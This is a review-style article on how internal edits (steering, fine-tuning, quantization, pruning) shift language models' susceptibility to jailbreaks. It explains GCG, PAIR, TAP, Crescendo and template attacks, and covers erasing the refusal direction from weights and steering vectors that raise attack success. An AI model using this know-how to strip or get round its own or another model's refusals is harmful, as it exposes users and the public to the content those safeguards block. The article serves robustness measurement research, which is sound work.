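# How steering, fine-tuning, quantization and pruning change a language model's resistance to different kinds of jailbreak

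## Jailbreak attacks, edits to a model, and the measurement of success

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. After release, companies and hobbyists often fine-tune models on new data, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, or steer their internal activity toward some trait. Each of these is an internal edit, meaning a change made after safety training to a model's weights, activations or cached state rather than to its prompt. An edit can unintentionally weaken or strengthen a model's resistance to jailbreaks. It is less clear whether an edit changes resistance to every kind of jailbreak by the same amount.

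In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) put 56 questions of graded harmfulness to Vicuna 13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, and to a compressed copy that stores each weight in 4 bits. When the questions were asked plainly, the original complied with 33.9% of them and the compressed copy with 44.6%. Under GCG, an attack in which a computer search builds a string of text to append to the question, the success rate was 92.9% on the original and 66.1% on the compressed copy. Compression therefore seems to have made the model less safe against plain questions but safer against GCG. The compressed copy answered only six more plain questions than the original, which could well be chance, and fifteen fewer under GCG.

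### How safety training produces refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and at that stage nothing stops it from continuing a harmful request like any other text. Developers then fine-tune it for conversation on examples of good replies and on comparisons in which people or another model preferred one reply to another. The preferred replies include refusals of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 510 harmful behaviours with a common testing procedure, describes the result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) describes unsafe capabilities after such training as suppressed rather than erased, which is why a new wording or a small change inside the model can bring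 them back.

Models differ widely in how much of this training they get. Meta put Llama 2 Chat through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people attack the model and the developers train it against the attacks they find. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned an earlier Llama model on conversations with closed models such as GPT-4, so Vicuna presumably learned to refuse largely by imitating those models. When Mazeika and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to the 13-billion-parameter versions of both models, Vicuna complied with 13.5% and Llama 2 with 0.5%.

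### Four kinds of attack

Surveys usually sort attacks by access. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a white-box attacker has the model's parameters, a black-box attacker sees only its replies, and a grey-box attacker also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). For edited models, whether the attack text depends on the model matters just as much. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) classify attacks driven by another language model as black-box but call them the most adaptive of that group.

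A template attack inserts a harmful request into a fixed prompt written by a person. The prompt might assign the model a role, forbid typical refusal phrases, or demand a reply that begins by agreeing. The attacker uses the same prompt for every model and needs no knowledge of the model being attacked. Success rates vary widely between models. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried one popular template on 100 harmful requests. It worked on 90% of them with Vicuna and on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against that template.

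A gradient-optimized attack is text that a search has fitted to one model. The standard example, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), appends a suffix to the request and changes its tokens step by step so as to reduce

loss(x) = −log p(t | x)

where x is the whole prompt, t is an affirmative opening for the reply, and p is the probability that the target model gives to that opening. The gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change this loss, points to promising token swaps. GCG therefore needs the weights. The search also aims only at the opening words, on the expectation that a model which has begun to comply will carry on. Mazeika and colleagues report about twenty minutes on a data-centre processor to build one such prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model. Variants fit one suffix to many requests, or to several models at once in the hope that it will work on others.

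In a search-based attack, a second language model rewrites the prompt. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes how PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) works: the attacker model writes a prompt, submits it to the target, and revises it based on the reply. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) does the same along several branches and drops the unpromising ones. Both produce ordinary prose and need only the target's replies, but the final prompt depends on those replies. Some methods span more than one category. AutoDAN is part template and part search, because it evolves handwritten templates with a genetic algorithm.

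A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies Crescendo, which begins with harmless-looking questions and refers back to the model's own answers to move gradually toward the forbidden content. Crescendo needs no access to the model's internals, and a person can often carry it out by hand. Later prompts in multi-turn attacks can depend on earlier replies (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026), so an edit to the model that changes an early answer may also change the rest of the attack.

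Mazeika and colleagues tried most of these methods on the same 200 self-contained requests, with the same judge. The last two columns give the resulting success rates.

| Attack | Kind | What the attacker must see | Does the text adapt to the model? | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | none | nothing | no | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten wrappers | template | nothing | no | 46.9% | 0.6% |
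| GCG | gradient-optimized | weights and gradients | yes | 87.0% | 28.0% |
| PAIR | search-based | replies | yes | 59.0% | 15.0% |
| TAP | search-based | replies | yes | 71.4% | 10.5% |
| Crescendo | multi-turn | replies | yes | not tested | not tested |

The wrappers more than tripled Vicuna's compliance but left Llama 2's almost unchanged. In the whole study, every attack failed badly on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. The ranking of models by resistance can therefore depend on the attack, even before anyone edits them. The starting rates also limit how large an edit's measured effect can be, because a rate of 0.6% cannot fall by much and a rate of 87% can rise by at most 13 percentage points.

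### Four kinds of edit

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. As the model processes a prompt, each layer holds a long list of numbers for every token, the activation h. Steering adds a fixed vector v to it:

h' = h + m·v

The multiplier m sets the strength of the steering, and a negative m reverses its direction. Li and colleagues build the vector v from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. One answer displays a trait such as openness, and the other displays its opposite. They record the activation at that letter in each prompt, subtract one activation from the other, and average the differences over all pairs. Most of the traits they chose are not explicitly related to refusal. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector.

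Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. The purpose may be harmless, such as teaching the model medical vocabulary, but Wu and colleagues list fine-tuning as a type of attack because a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

Quantization rounds the weights. In its simplest form it replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

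w' = s · round(w / s)

Quantizing a model to 4 bits per weight leaves only 16 possible values for the weights in each group that shares a step size. The rounding errors are small and spread through the whole model, and nobody chooses them for their effect on behaviour.

Pruning sets selected weights to zero or removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Related methods leave the weights unchanged and discard part of the cache that stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed.

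### The refusal direction

To say how any of these edits bears on refusal, researchers need something inside the model to measure. Most of them use the refusal direction, which comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and took the difference between the average activations:

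r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts while changing the model's other behavior least.

Two tests support the claim that r controls refusal and does not merely accompany it. One erases the direction. With r̂ for r scaled to length one, the operation

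h' = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

removes from every activation, at every layer and position, whatever part lies along r. Under this change the models stopped refusing most of the 100 harmful requests of Chao and colleagues, nearly all of which they had refused before. The other test adds r at a single layer while the model reads harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

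Anyone with the weights can also make the erasure permanent by altering every matrix that writes to the activations so that it never writes along r. The effect is exactly the same. After this edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the test requests from Mazeika and colleagues. Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% without its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 22.6% when the prompt was included. This gap casts doubt on the idea that a single direction carries all of refusal, since Llama 2 with its system prompt still failed to comply with most requests after the direction was removed. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the prompt's wording alone explains the gap.

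*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two later findings that further complicate the picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, so a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Definitions of the refusal direction also vary. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two definitions can give different directions when a model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. The direction is still a useful measure, but it is an average over a particular set of prompts.

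### Success rates, judges, and attacks made for another model

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a judge says the model fulfilled. For N attempts,

ASR = (1/N) · Σ J(reply, request)

where the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Belkhiter and colleagues list three sorts of judge: human readers, a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, and another language model. The choice matters, since the six automatic judges that Chao and colleagues compared agreed with human labels between 56% and 91% of the time. The standard of success matters too. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt even if the resulting code is faulty, so that a clumsy model does not pass for a safe one. That rule is helpful with edited models, which may have lost some skill.

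Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. They argue that two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each ASR is a valid measure of its own. The definition of that probability includes the system on which the attacker built the attack. They call an attack direct if it was built on the system under test, and a transfer attack if it was built on a different one. Researchers can therefore test an edited model in two ways. They can replay an attack made against the original model without changing it (a transferred attack), or repeat the search from the start against the edited model (a re-run attack).

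On the compressed Vicuna, GCG prompts optimised against the original model succeeded 42.9% of the time, while prompts optimised against the compressed model succeeded 66.1% of the time. In the related case of defences added to a model, Chao and colleagues point out that transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because a real attacker could adapt. A template involves no search, so reusing it is the same as running the attack again on the changed model. When a study compares a template with a transferred GCG suffix, the two therefore differ both in the kind of attack and in whether the text was fitted to the model before it changed.

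The disputed quantity is an interaction, meaning the change an edit causes in ASR under one attack minus the change it causes under another. For the compressed Vicuna, with GCG re-run, it is (66.1 − 92.9) − (44.6 − 33.9), or −37.5 percentage points. An edit that shifted both rates equally would give zero. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that papers on multi-turn attacks differ in their requests, judges, turn limits and stopping rules, so both changes need to come from the same study.

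Current benchmarks don't quite provide this measure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a resilience gap, which is the drop in a system's rate of safe replies when the same requests are put inside a jailbreak. Across eight open-weight systems, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, although three of the eight gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this, including genuine robustness, failure to understand the transformed prompts, and refusals triggered by the jailbreak's appearance. Measuring the gap before and after an edit would show whether the edit affects replies to jailbreaks differently from replies to plain requests, but the benchmark excludes multi-turn attacks and models with modified weights.

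### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence on edited models concerns open-weight models of about 3 to 32 billion parameters, the range that Li and colleagues tested. Outsiders can steer, quantize or prune a model only if they have its weights, and models of this size run on hardware that a university can afford. It is uncertain how far the results apply to larger systems. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But Maple and colleagues found a mean resilience gap of about 21 points among their three systems of 31 billion parameters or fewer, compared with 7.57 points across all eight, though three systems are too few to be conclusive. Outsiders can at most fine-tune the largest commercial models through the provider's own service, so there is little public evidence on how the other edits would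 affect them.

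## What a single refusal threshold would predict

The compressed Vicuna complied more often than the original with plain questions but less often with GCG prompts. Plain questions and GCG prompts may therefore get past refusal by different mechanisms. A model with a single mechanism would also show changes of different sizes, though, because the same shift in its refusal threshold changes an attack success rate much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

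Suppose that on each prompt a model has a refusal margin m, which is positive when the model leans toward refusing and negative when it leans toward complying. The logistic function turns this margin into a probability:

p(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

An attack lowers m, and a stronger attack lowers it further. Suppose an edit lowers m by another 1.5 on every prompt, whatever the attack. In this hypothetical example, an attack that succeeded 4% of the time before the edit would succeed about 16% of the time after it. One that started at 50% would reach 82%, and one that started at 95% would reach 99%. The gains are 12, 32 and 4 percentage points. Someone who compared the last two attacks would report an interaction of 28 points, although the edit lowered m by the same amount for both.

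Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), remove this distortion. In the model above, the log-odds equal −m, so they rise by exactly 1.5 for all three attacks. Log-odds are therefore a better scale than percentage points for comparing attacks with different baselines.

Comparing ASRs in log-odds can still mislead, because an ASR is an average over requests that differ. Two attacks can both succeed half the time even if one leaves every request at m = 0 and the other leaves half the requests at −4 and half at +4. The same shift of 1.5 then raises the first attack's ASR to 82% but the second's to only 54%. Researchers therefore need results for each request, ideally from several replies, as well as the two averages.

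An edit might also shrink margins toward zero instead of shifting them all one way:

m' = a·m, with a between 0 and 1

Every probability then moves toward 50%. With a = 0.27, Vicuna's compliance with plain questions would go from 33.9% to about 46%, and its ASR under GCG from 92.9% to about 67%. Belkhiter and colleagues measured 44.6% and 66.1%. A single margin can therefore reproduce both the rise in compliance with plain questions and the fall in ASR under GCG. This is weak evidence that the margin shrank, since many other fits are possible with only 56 questions and a loss of almost three quarters of the margin would be very large. But changes in opposite directions are poor evidence of separate mechanisms when one baseline is below 50% and the other above it. Shrinkage would explain them less easily if both baselines were on the same side of 50%.

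### Five explanations and their predictions

At least five explanations could account for a difference between attacks:

- **Shared threshold:** all attacks and edits push on one refusal margin and differ only in how far.
- **Fitted attack:** an optimized prompt fails after the edit because the search fitted it to the old model.
- **Separate routes:** different kinds of attack defeat different parts of the model's safety behaviour.
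- **Lost ability:** the edited model can no longer follow the attack or write the answer.
- **Measurement error:** the difference comes from small samples, unstable replies or a faulty judge.

| Explanation | Transferred against re-run attacks | Benign requests | Random edits of equal size | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | Both move in the same direction as templates | Refusals fall if attacks succeed more, and rise if attacks succeed less | Each random edit moves all attacks together, up or down | Equal shifts, or equal shrinkage toward zero |
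| Fitted attack | The transferred attack fails, and a new search recovers most of the loss | No change | They break the transferred attack too | Only the transferred attack is out of line |
| Separate routes | The difference remains after a new search | Refusals may change only for requests that resemble one kind of attack | No consistent difference between kinds of attack | Unequal shifts, perhaps with opposite signs |
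| Lost ability | Both fail | The model also does worse on harmless tasks in the same format | Similar losses if they damage ability as much | Larger drops for attacks that demand more skill |
| Measurement error | Differences change when researchers repeat the test | Individual labels change in both directions, with little net change | Differences as large as those from the real edit | Differences close to zero, or dependent on the judge |

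More than one explanation can hold at once. When Belkhiter and colleagues replayed the original GCG prompts on the compressed Vicuna, 28 fewer succeeded than before, and a new search made up for 13 of them. The fitted-attack explanation can therefore account for 13 of the lost successes, leaving 15 for the other explanations. Those 15 may overstate the compressed model's resistance, because rounding can make gradients less useful to the new search.

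Benign requests can help test whether a model has a shared refusal threshold. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. This is a shift of about 0.43 toward refusal on the log-odds scale. The original refused 17.2% of plain, safe requests, so the same shift should have raised that rate to about 24%, but it fell by 0.4 percentage points. Refusals of benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak did rise, from 9.5% to 15.2%. This suggests that quantization changed the model's reaction to jailbreak style more than its general tendency to refuse. A shared threshold could still explain the results if most of the plain requests were far from it. The result for jailbreak-styled benign requests also came from an exploratory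 test.

The check has to be done for each model separately, because pooled results can hide opposite changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the pooled rate of refusing safe requests only from 18.6% to 19.1%. Within individual models, the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

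Measurement error is also larger than one might expect from a deterministic test. Kaya started each model's reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and compared 8-bit copies with the originals. The judge's label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points because replies became harmless about as often as they became harmful. A researcher who looked only at the prompts whose replies became harmful could have mistaken these changes for a loss of safety.

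### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The older theoretical case for separate routes comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3. It distinguishes two ways safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly conflicts with its training to refuse. A prompt that demands an agreeable opening exploits this conflict, because a refusal would not fit what the model has already written. The second is mismatched generalization, where a model has skills that its safety training never covered. For example, a model whose safety training covered only requests in ordinary language may understand an encoded request and answer it.

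These failures should respond to different edits. Weakening instruction-following should make attacks based on competing objectives less effective, while removing a rare skill, such as decoding, should do the same for attacks based on mismatched generalization. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did not edit any models, but they saw a comparable difference between models. Encoded requests that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the input was too complex for it. This is also consistent with a missing ability, so it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo had better defences.

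Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's distinction between competing objectives and mismatched generalization doesn't match the one between template attacks and gradient-optimized attacks. Many handwritten templates and GCG both exploit competing objectives by trying to make the model open with agreement. GCG's garbled suffixes are also unlike most safety-training data, so they may benefit from mismatched generalization too. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt got their best results by combining the two kinds of failure. Separate routes could explain this, but a shared threshold also predicts it, because two effects that reduce the same margin add up.

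A newer theory combines elements of both explanations. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat the change from a harmful prompt to its jailbreak version as a continuous path X(η) through the space of input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. They add up the resulting movement in a signal Φ that separates answering from refusing:

ΔΦ = ∫ P·J(X)·X'(η) dη

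Here J measures how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the input, and P keeps only the part of that response relevant to answering or refusing. The jailbreak succeeds if the total movement takes the signal from the refusal region to the answering region. So far, the theory resembles a single threshold.

But Chen and colleagues also prove that the movement has several sources inside the model. They consider only input changes that leave the model's reading of the request as harmful intact. Some of these changes alter how strongly that reading influences refusal. Others act through what the researchers call a side-channel, which affects refusal without involving the reading of harm. An edit to the model could change one source more than another and so favour one kind of attack, even if every attack ends at the same threshold. In experiments on several models and attack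 methods, the movement in successful jailbreaks mostly followed the side-channel, so there is little sign that the attacks relied on different sources. The theory assumes that the model's reading of harm responds to only a limited set of small input changes, which is hard to verify.

### Thin margins under quantization

If the shared-threshold explanation is right, edits should mostly change the outcome on prompts that were already close to the threshold. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for quantization, though mostly for decisions other than refusal. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat rounding as random noise added to a margin. If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a decision flips with probability

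P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. A decision whose margin equals σ flips about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 3σ about 0.1% of the time.

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score replies so that a developer can choose between them. Between 89% and 100% of the flips involved margins below 2σ. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, usually by 20% to 45%. It did worse on chat models acting as judges. For one 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because the model also reversed decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ. The chat-model result is more relevant to jailbreaks because refusals also come from models that generate text.

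The number of flips also depends on how many margins are close to zero. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared the next-token choices of 19 models with those of 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. For small changes she derives

flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ(0) · E|Δg|

where ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero and E|Δg| is the average distance by which the edit moves a margin. The factor of one half is there because only movement toward the boundary can change a choice, and compression moved margins in either direction about equally often. Applied to jailbreaks, the formula implies that an attack which leaves many requests close to the threshold will look sensitive to almost any edit.

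Other studies also suggest that quantization mostly changes decisions that were already close. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that the original Clef-flash model gave its preferred answer less than 70% probability on 16.3% of questions, and that these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the answers that quantization changed, depending on the number format. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), quantized tool-using agents mostly repeated errors that the originals already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. According to *QuantiBias* (2026), safety training directly reinforces the refusal of overtly harmful requests, so those refusals have wide margins and survive quantization, while biased answers to open-ended questions become more common. A jailbreak narrows the margin, which could make these refusals vulnerable to quantization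 without any separate mechanism.

However, quantization may shrink margins instead of adding random noise. Kaya gives this as a result of *Which decisions low-bit quantization breaks, and how to predict them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026), a study of sixteen models, along with the finding that quantization affects some kinds of decision more than others. Wu and colleagues propose that the shrinkage is roughly linear, according to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a compressed decision model. Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so shrinkage alone would leave the model's preferred choice unchanged. It would make that choice less certain, which matters when the model samples its replies or when some noise is also present.

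Shewale and colleagues also found that margins shrank by an amount that depended on the quantization method, but accounting for this did not improve their predictions on new comparisons.

Razan and Shivam (2026) deal with refusal itself in *A first-order theory of decision flips under post-training quantization*. A first-order theory approximates the change in a margin by multiplying the error e in each weight w by the margin's sensitivity to that weight, and adding up the results:

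Δm ≈ Σ (∂m/∂w) · e

If the errors pointed in random directions, this sum would behave much like the noise in Shewale and colleagues' formula. Razan and Shivam compared random noise with real 4-bit rounding, using the margin on the reply's first token. Kaya reports that the refusals that broke were those that were weakest in the original model, as the theory predicts. But real rounding flipped more decisions than the noise model predicted.

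In Kaya's experiments, random errors of the same size as the rounding error had almost no effect on compliance on average, while the actual rounding error shifted compliance in two of three models. The size of a margin can therefore help predict which refusals are fragile, but not whether a particular compressed copy will refuse more or less often than the original.

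## Steering experiments

Steering gives a cleaner test of a shared refusal threshold than quantization does, because a developer can choose the direction of a steering vector but not of rounding errors. If every attack depends on one threshold, a vector that pushes the model toward compliance should help all of them, and the reversed vector should hinder them all. Researchers have tested this mostly with jailbreak templates, less often with search-based attacks, and rarely with gradient-optimized ones.

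### Trait vectors with and without a template

Li and colleagues built nine steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They added each vector to six models at strengths from −1.5 to +1.5 and tested the models on the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They sent each request both unmodified and inside two templates from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt: prefix injection, which instructs the model to open with an agreeable sentence, and refusal suppression, which forbids the usual language of refusal. GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

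Steering raised ASR by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, while a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. The table gives the average absolute change in ASR across all traits and strengths.

| Model | Plain request (points) | Prefix injection (points) | Refusal suppression (points) |
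|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Only the three larger Qwen models changed far more under a template than on plain requests. Changes of one to four points are also hard to tell from noise, because each result comes from a single run on 100 requests, and one changed reply shifts it by about one point. The average ignores the sign of each change, so random increases and decreases don't cancel out.

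Li and colleagues describe this as stronger amplification under simple template attacks, meaning stronger than under plain requests. Their March 2026 preprint tests no GCG, PAIR or other optimized attack, so it cannot show that steering helps templates more than it helps optimized attacks. The abstract of the version published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026 gives the same largest rise and fall and mentions no optimized attack.

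A shared threshold would explain much of why steering changes compliance more on templates than on plain requests. Unsteered Qwen 14B complied with 4% of plain requests. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds of compliance by 0.8, upward with some vectors and downward with others. The 4% would become 8.5% or 1.8%, an average change of 3.3 points, which matches the table. The same shift would move an attack that started at 50% by 19 points, close to the 20.6 and 15.6 points that Li and colleagues measured for the two templates. But it would move an attack that started at 10% by only 7.5 points, so the explanation works only if both templates succeeded on a sizeable share of requests before steering.

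In an illustration, Li and colleagues put the ASR of Qwen 14B after steering toward self-awareness at 42% on plain requests and 80% on requests with a template. The 42% doesn't fit well with the rest of their results, because it would be a rise of 38 points from 4%, and they describe the changes on plain requests as typically below 15 points.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict its effect on safety, so Li and colleagues looked at the geometry. For each vector v they measured the cosine similarity with the refusal direction r̂, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. They then computed how fast ASR changed with the strength of steering,

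slope(v) = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

and fitted a straight line to the nine vectors of each model:

slope(v) = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r̂) + error

Under prefix injection, cosine similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in slope in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised ASR, and vectors that pointed along it lowered ASR. In the sixth model, Qwen 3B, cosine similarity explained only 2%. The same model gave good fits on plain requests (66%) and under refusal suppression (88%), so the poor fit was specific to prefix injection. Steering barely changed the success of prefix injection on Qwen 3B, which left little variation to explain.

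The slopes of the fitted lines can also be checked against a single logistic threshold. For Qwen 14B, γ₁ was −20 on plain requests, −181 under prefix injection and −154 under refusal suppression. ASR was therefore about nine times as sensitive to a vector's overlap with the refusal direction under prefix injection as on plain requests, and about eight times as sensitive under refusal suppression. With a single logistic threshold, a small shift moves a rate of 50%, where the curve is steepest, about 6.5 times as far as a rate of 4%. The measured ratios are somewhat above that limit, but with nine vectors and one run per setting, the excess is too small to establish a separate mechanism for templates.

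Li and colleagues also found that γ₁ was steeper in larger models, and concluded that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. But their vectors differ in length between models, and cosine similarity ignores length, so part of the trend could come from longer vectors in larger models.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, they erased the refusal direction from each vector before steering, much as Arditi and colleagues had done with activations. This reduced the average change in ASR by 15% to 25% in the five models above 3 billion parameters, and by 11% in Qwen 3B. For Qwen 14B, the reduction was 24% on plain requests, 16% under prefix injection and 19% under refusal suppression. The refusal component therefore contributes to the effect in all three cases, with no sign that it matters more for the two jailbreak templates.

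But 75% to 85% of the effect remained, even though cosine similarity had predicted it well. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the missing component. A third possibility is that vectors opposed to refusal also share another property, such as a general push toward agreement, that causes most of the effect. Cosine similarity would then predict the effect because the two properties occur together.

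Refusals of benign requests changed as expected under a shared threshold. In the Qwen models, increasing the strength of the self-awareness vector, which opposes the refusal direction, reduced these refusals. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, sharply increased them. Loss of ability probably doesn't explain the results in the larger Qwen models, because Qwen 14B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 3.2 points across the three traits that Li and colleagues checked.

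### Compliance and formatting vectors under search-based attacks

Companies are more likely to steer for usefulness than for traits like survival instinct. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors meant to make a model more useful. They derived a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant reply and a refusal. They derived a JSON vector from prompts with and without a request for JSON, a standard format for structured data. On Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%.

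Xiong and colleagues then tested steered and unsteered copies of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench. They sent each request both unaltered and through CoP (Composition of Principles), a search-based attack in which a language-model agent combines methods of persuasion. They also ran PAIR and TAP, but only on Llama 2 and with 50 requests. They re-ran all three attacks on the steered models, so prompts that fit those models poorly cannot distort the comparison.

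The last column of the table converts their results to log-odds.

| Model and vector | Attack | Before steering | After steering | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | plain | 4% | 36% | +32 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | CoP | 73% | 93% | +20 | +1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | CoP | 77% | 95% | +18 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | PAIR | 10% | 20% | +10 | +0.8 |
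| Llama 2 7B, compliance | TAP | 20% | 34% | +14 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | plain | 0% | 11.5% | +11.5 | at least +2.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | CoP | 77% | 88.75% | +12 | +0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | PAIR | 10% | 14% | +4 | +0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | TAP | 20% | 26% | +6 | +0.3 |

Steering helped every attack, and Xiong and colleagues call it a force multiplier for jailbreaks. On Llama 3, however, the compliance vector raised ASR more on plain requests (32 points) than under CoP (20 points). In the larger Qwen models, steering had more effect under an attack than without one. Much of this contrast is due to the starting rates, since CoP already succeeded on about three quarters of requests on Llama 3 without steering and had limited room to improve.

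They don't account for all of it. If the compliance vector had shifted every log-odds by 2.6, CoP would have reached 97% on Llama 3, not 93%. The gap is wider for the JSON vector on Llama 2. Plain requests started with no successes in 400 attempts, and a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. But even if their true rate was 0.75%, about the highest plausible given that result, their log-odds shifted by 2.8, while CoP's shifted by only 0.9.

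A single threshold could still produce this if requests vary more in difficulty under CoP than when asked plainly. The search may find a strong prompt for most requests and nothing useful for the rest, in which case modest steering would not make the failed attacks succeed. A 7-billion-parameter model may also be unable to fulfill some requests even when it doesn't refuse them. Results for each request would help distinguish these possibilities.

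PAIR and TAP had too few successes to show a difference from CoP. Under compliance steering, PAIR's successes rose from 5 to 10 and TAP's from 10 to 17. Those counts are compatible with shifts from about zero to 1.6 or more, so they barely conflict, if at all, with the shift of 1.7 under CoP.

Results from a variant of the compliance vector suggest that the increases in ASR on plain requests and under CoP have a common cause. Xiong and colleagues derived the variant from a mixture of harmless instructions with compliant replies and harmful requests with refusals. On Llama 3, it left ASR at 5% on plain requests and 76% under CoP, close to the unsteered 4% and 73%. It still reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%. The extra training examples removed nearly all of the ASR increase in both conditions.

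### The first-token account

Xiong and colleagues explain these effects through the opening of the reply. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x splits into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

According to an earlier hypothesis called shallow safety alignment, safety training acts mainly on the first factor. A model that opens with an apology goes on to refuse, while one that starts answering tends to continue. A steering vector that makes an opening apology less likely would then change the whole reply. The JSON vector could do this even if it has no connection to harm, because a reply that starts with a bracket can't start with an apology.

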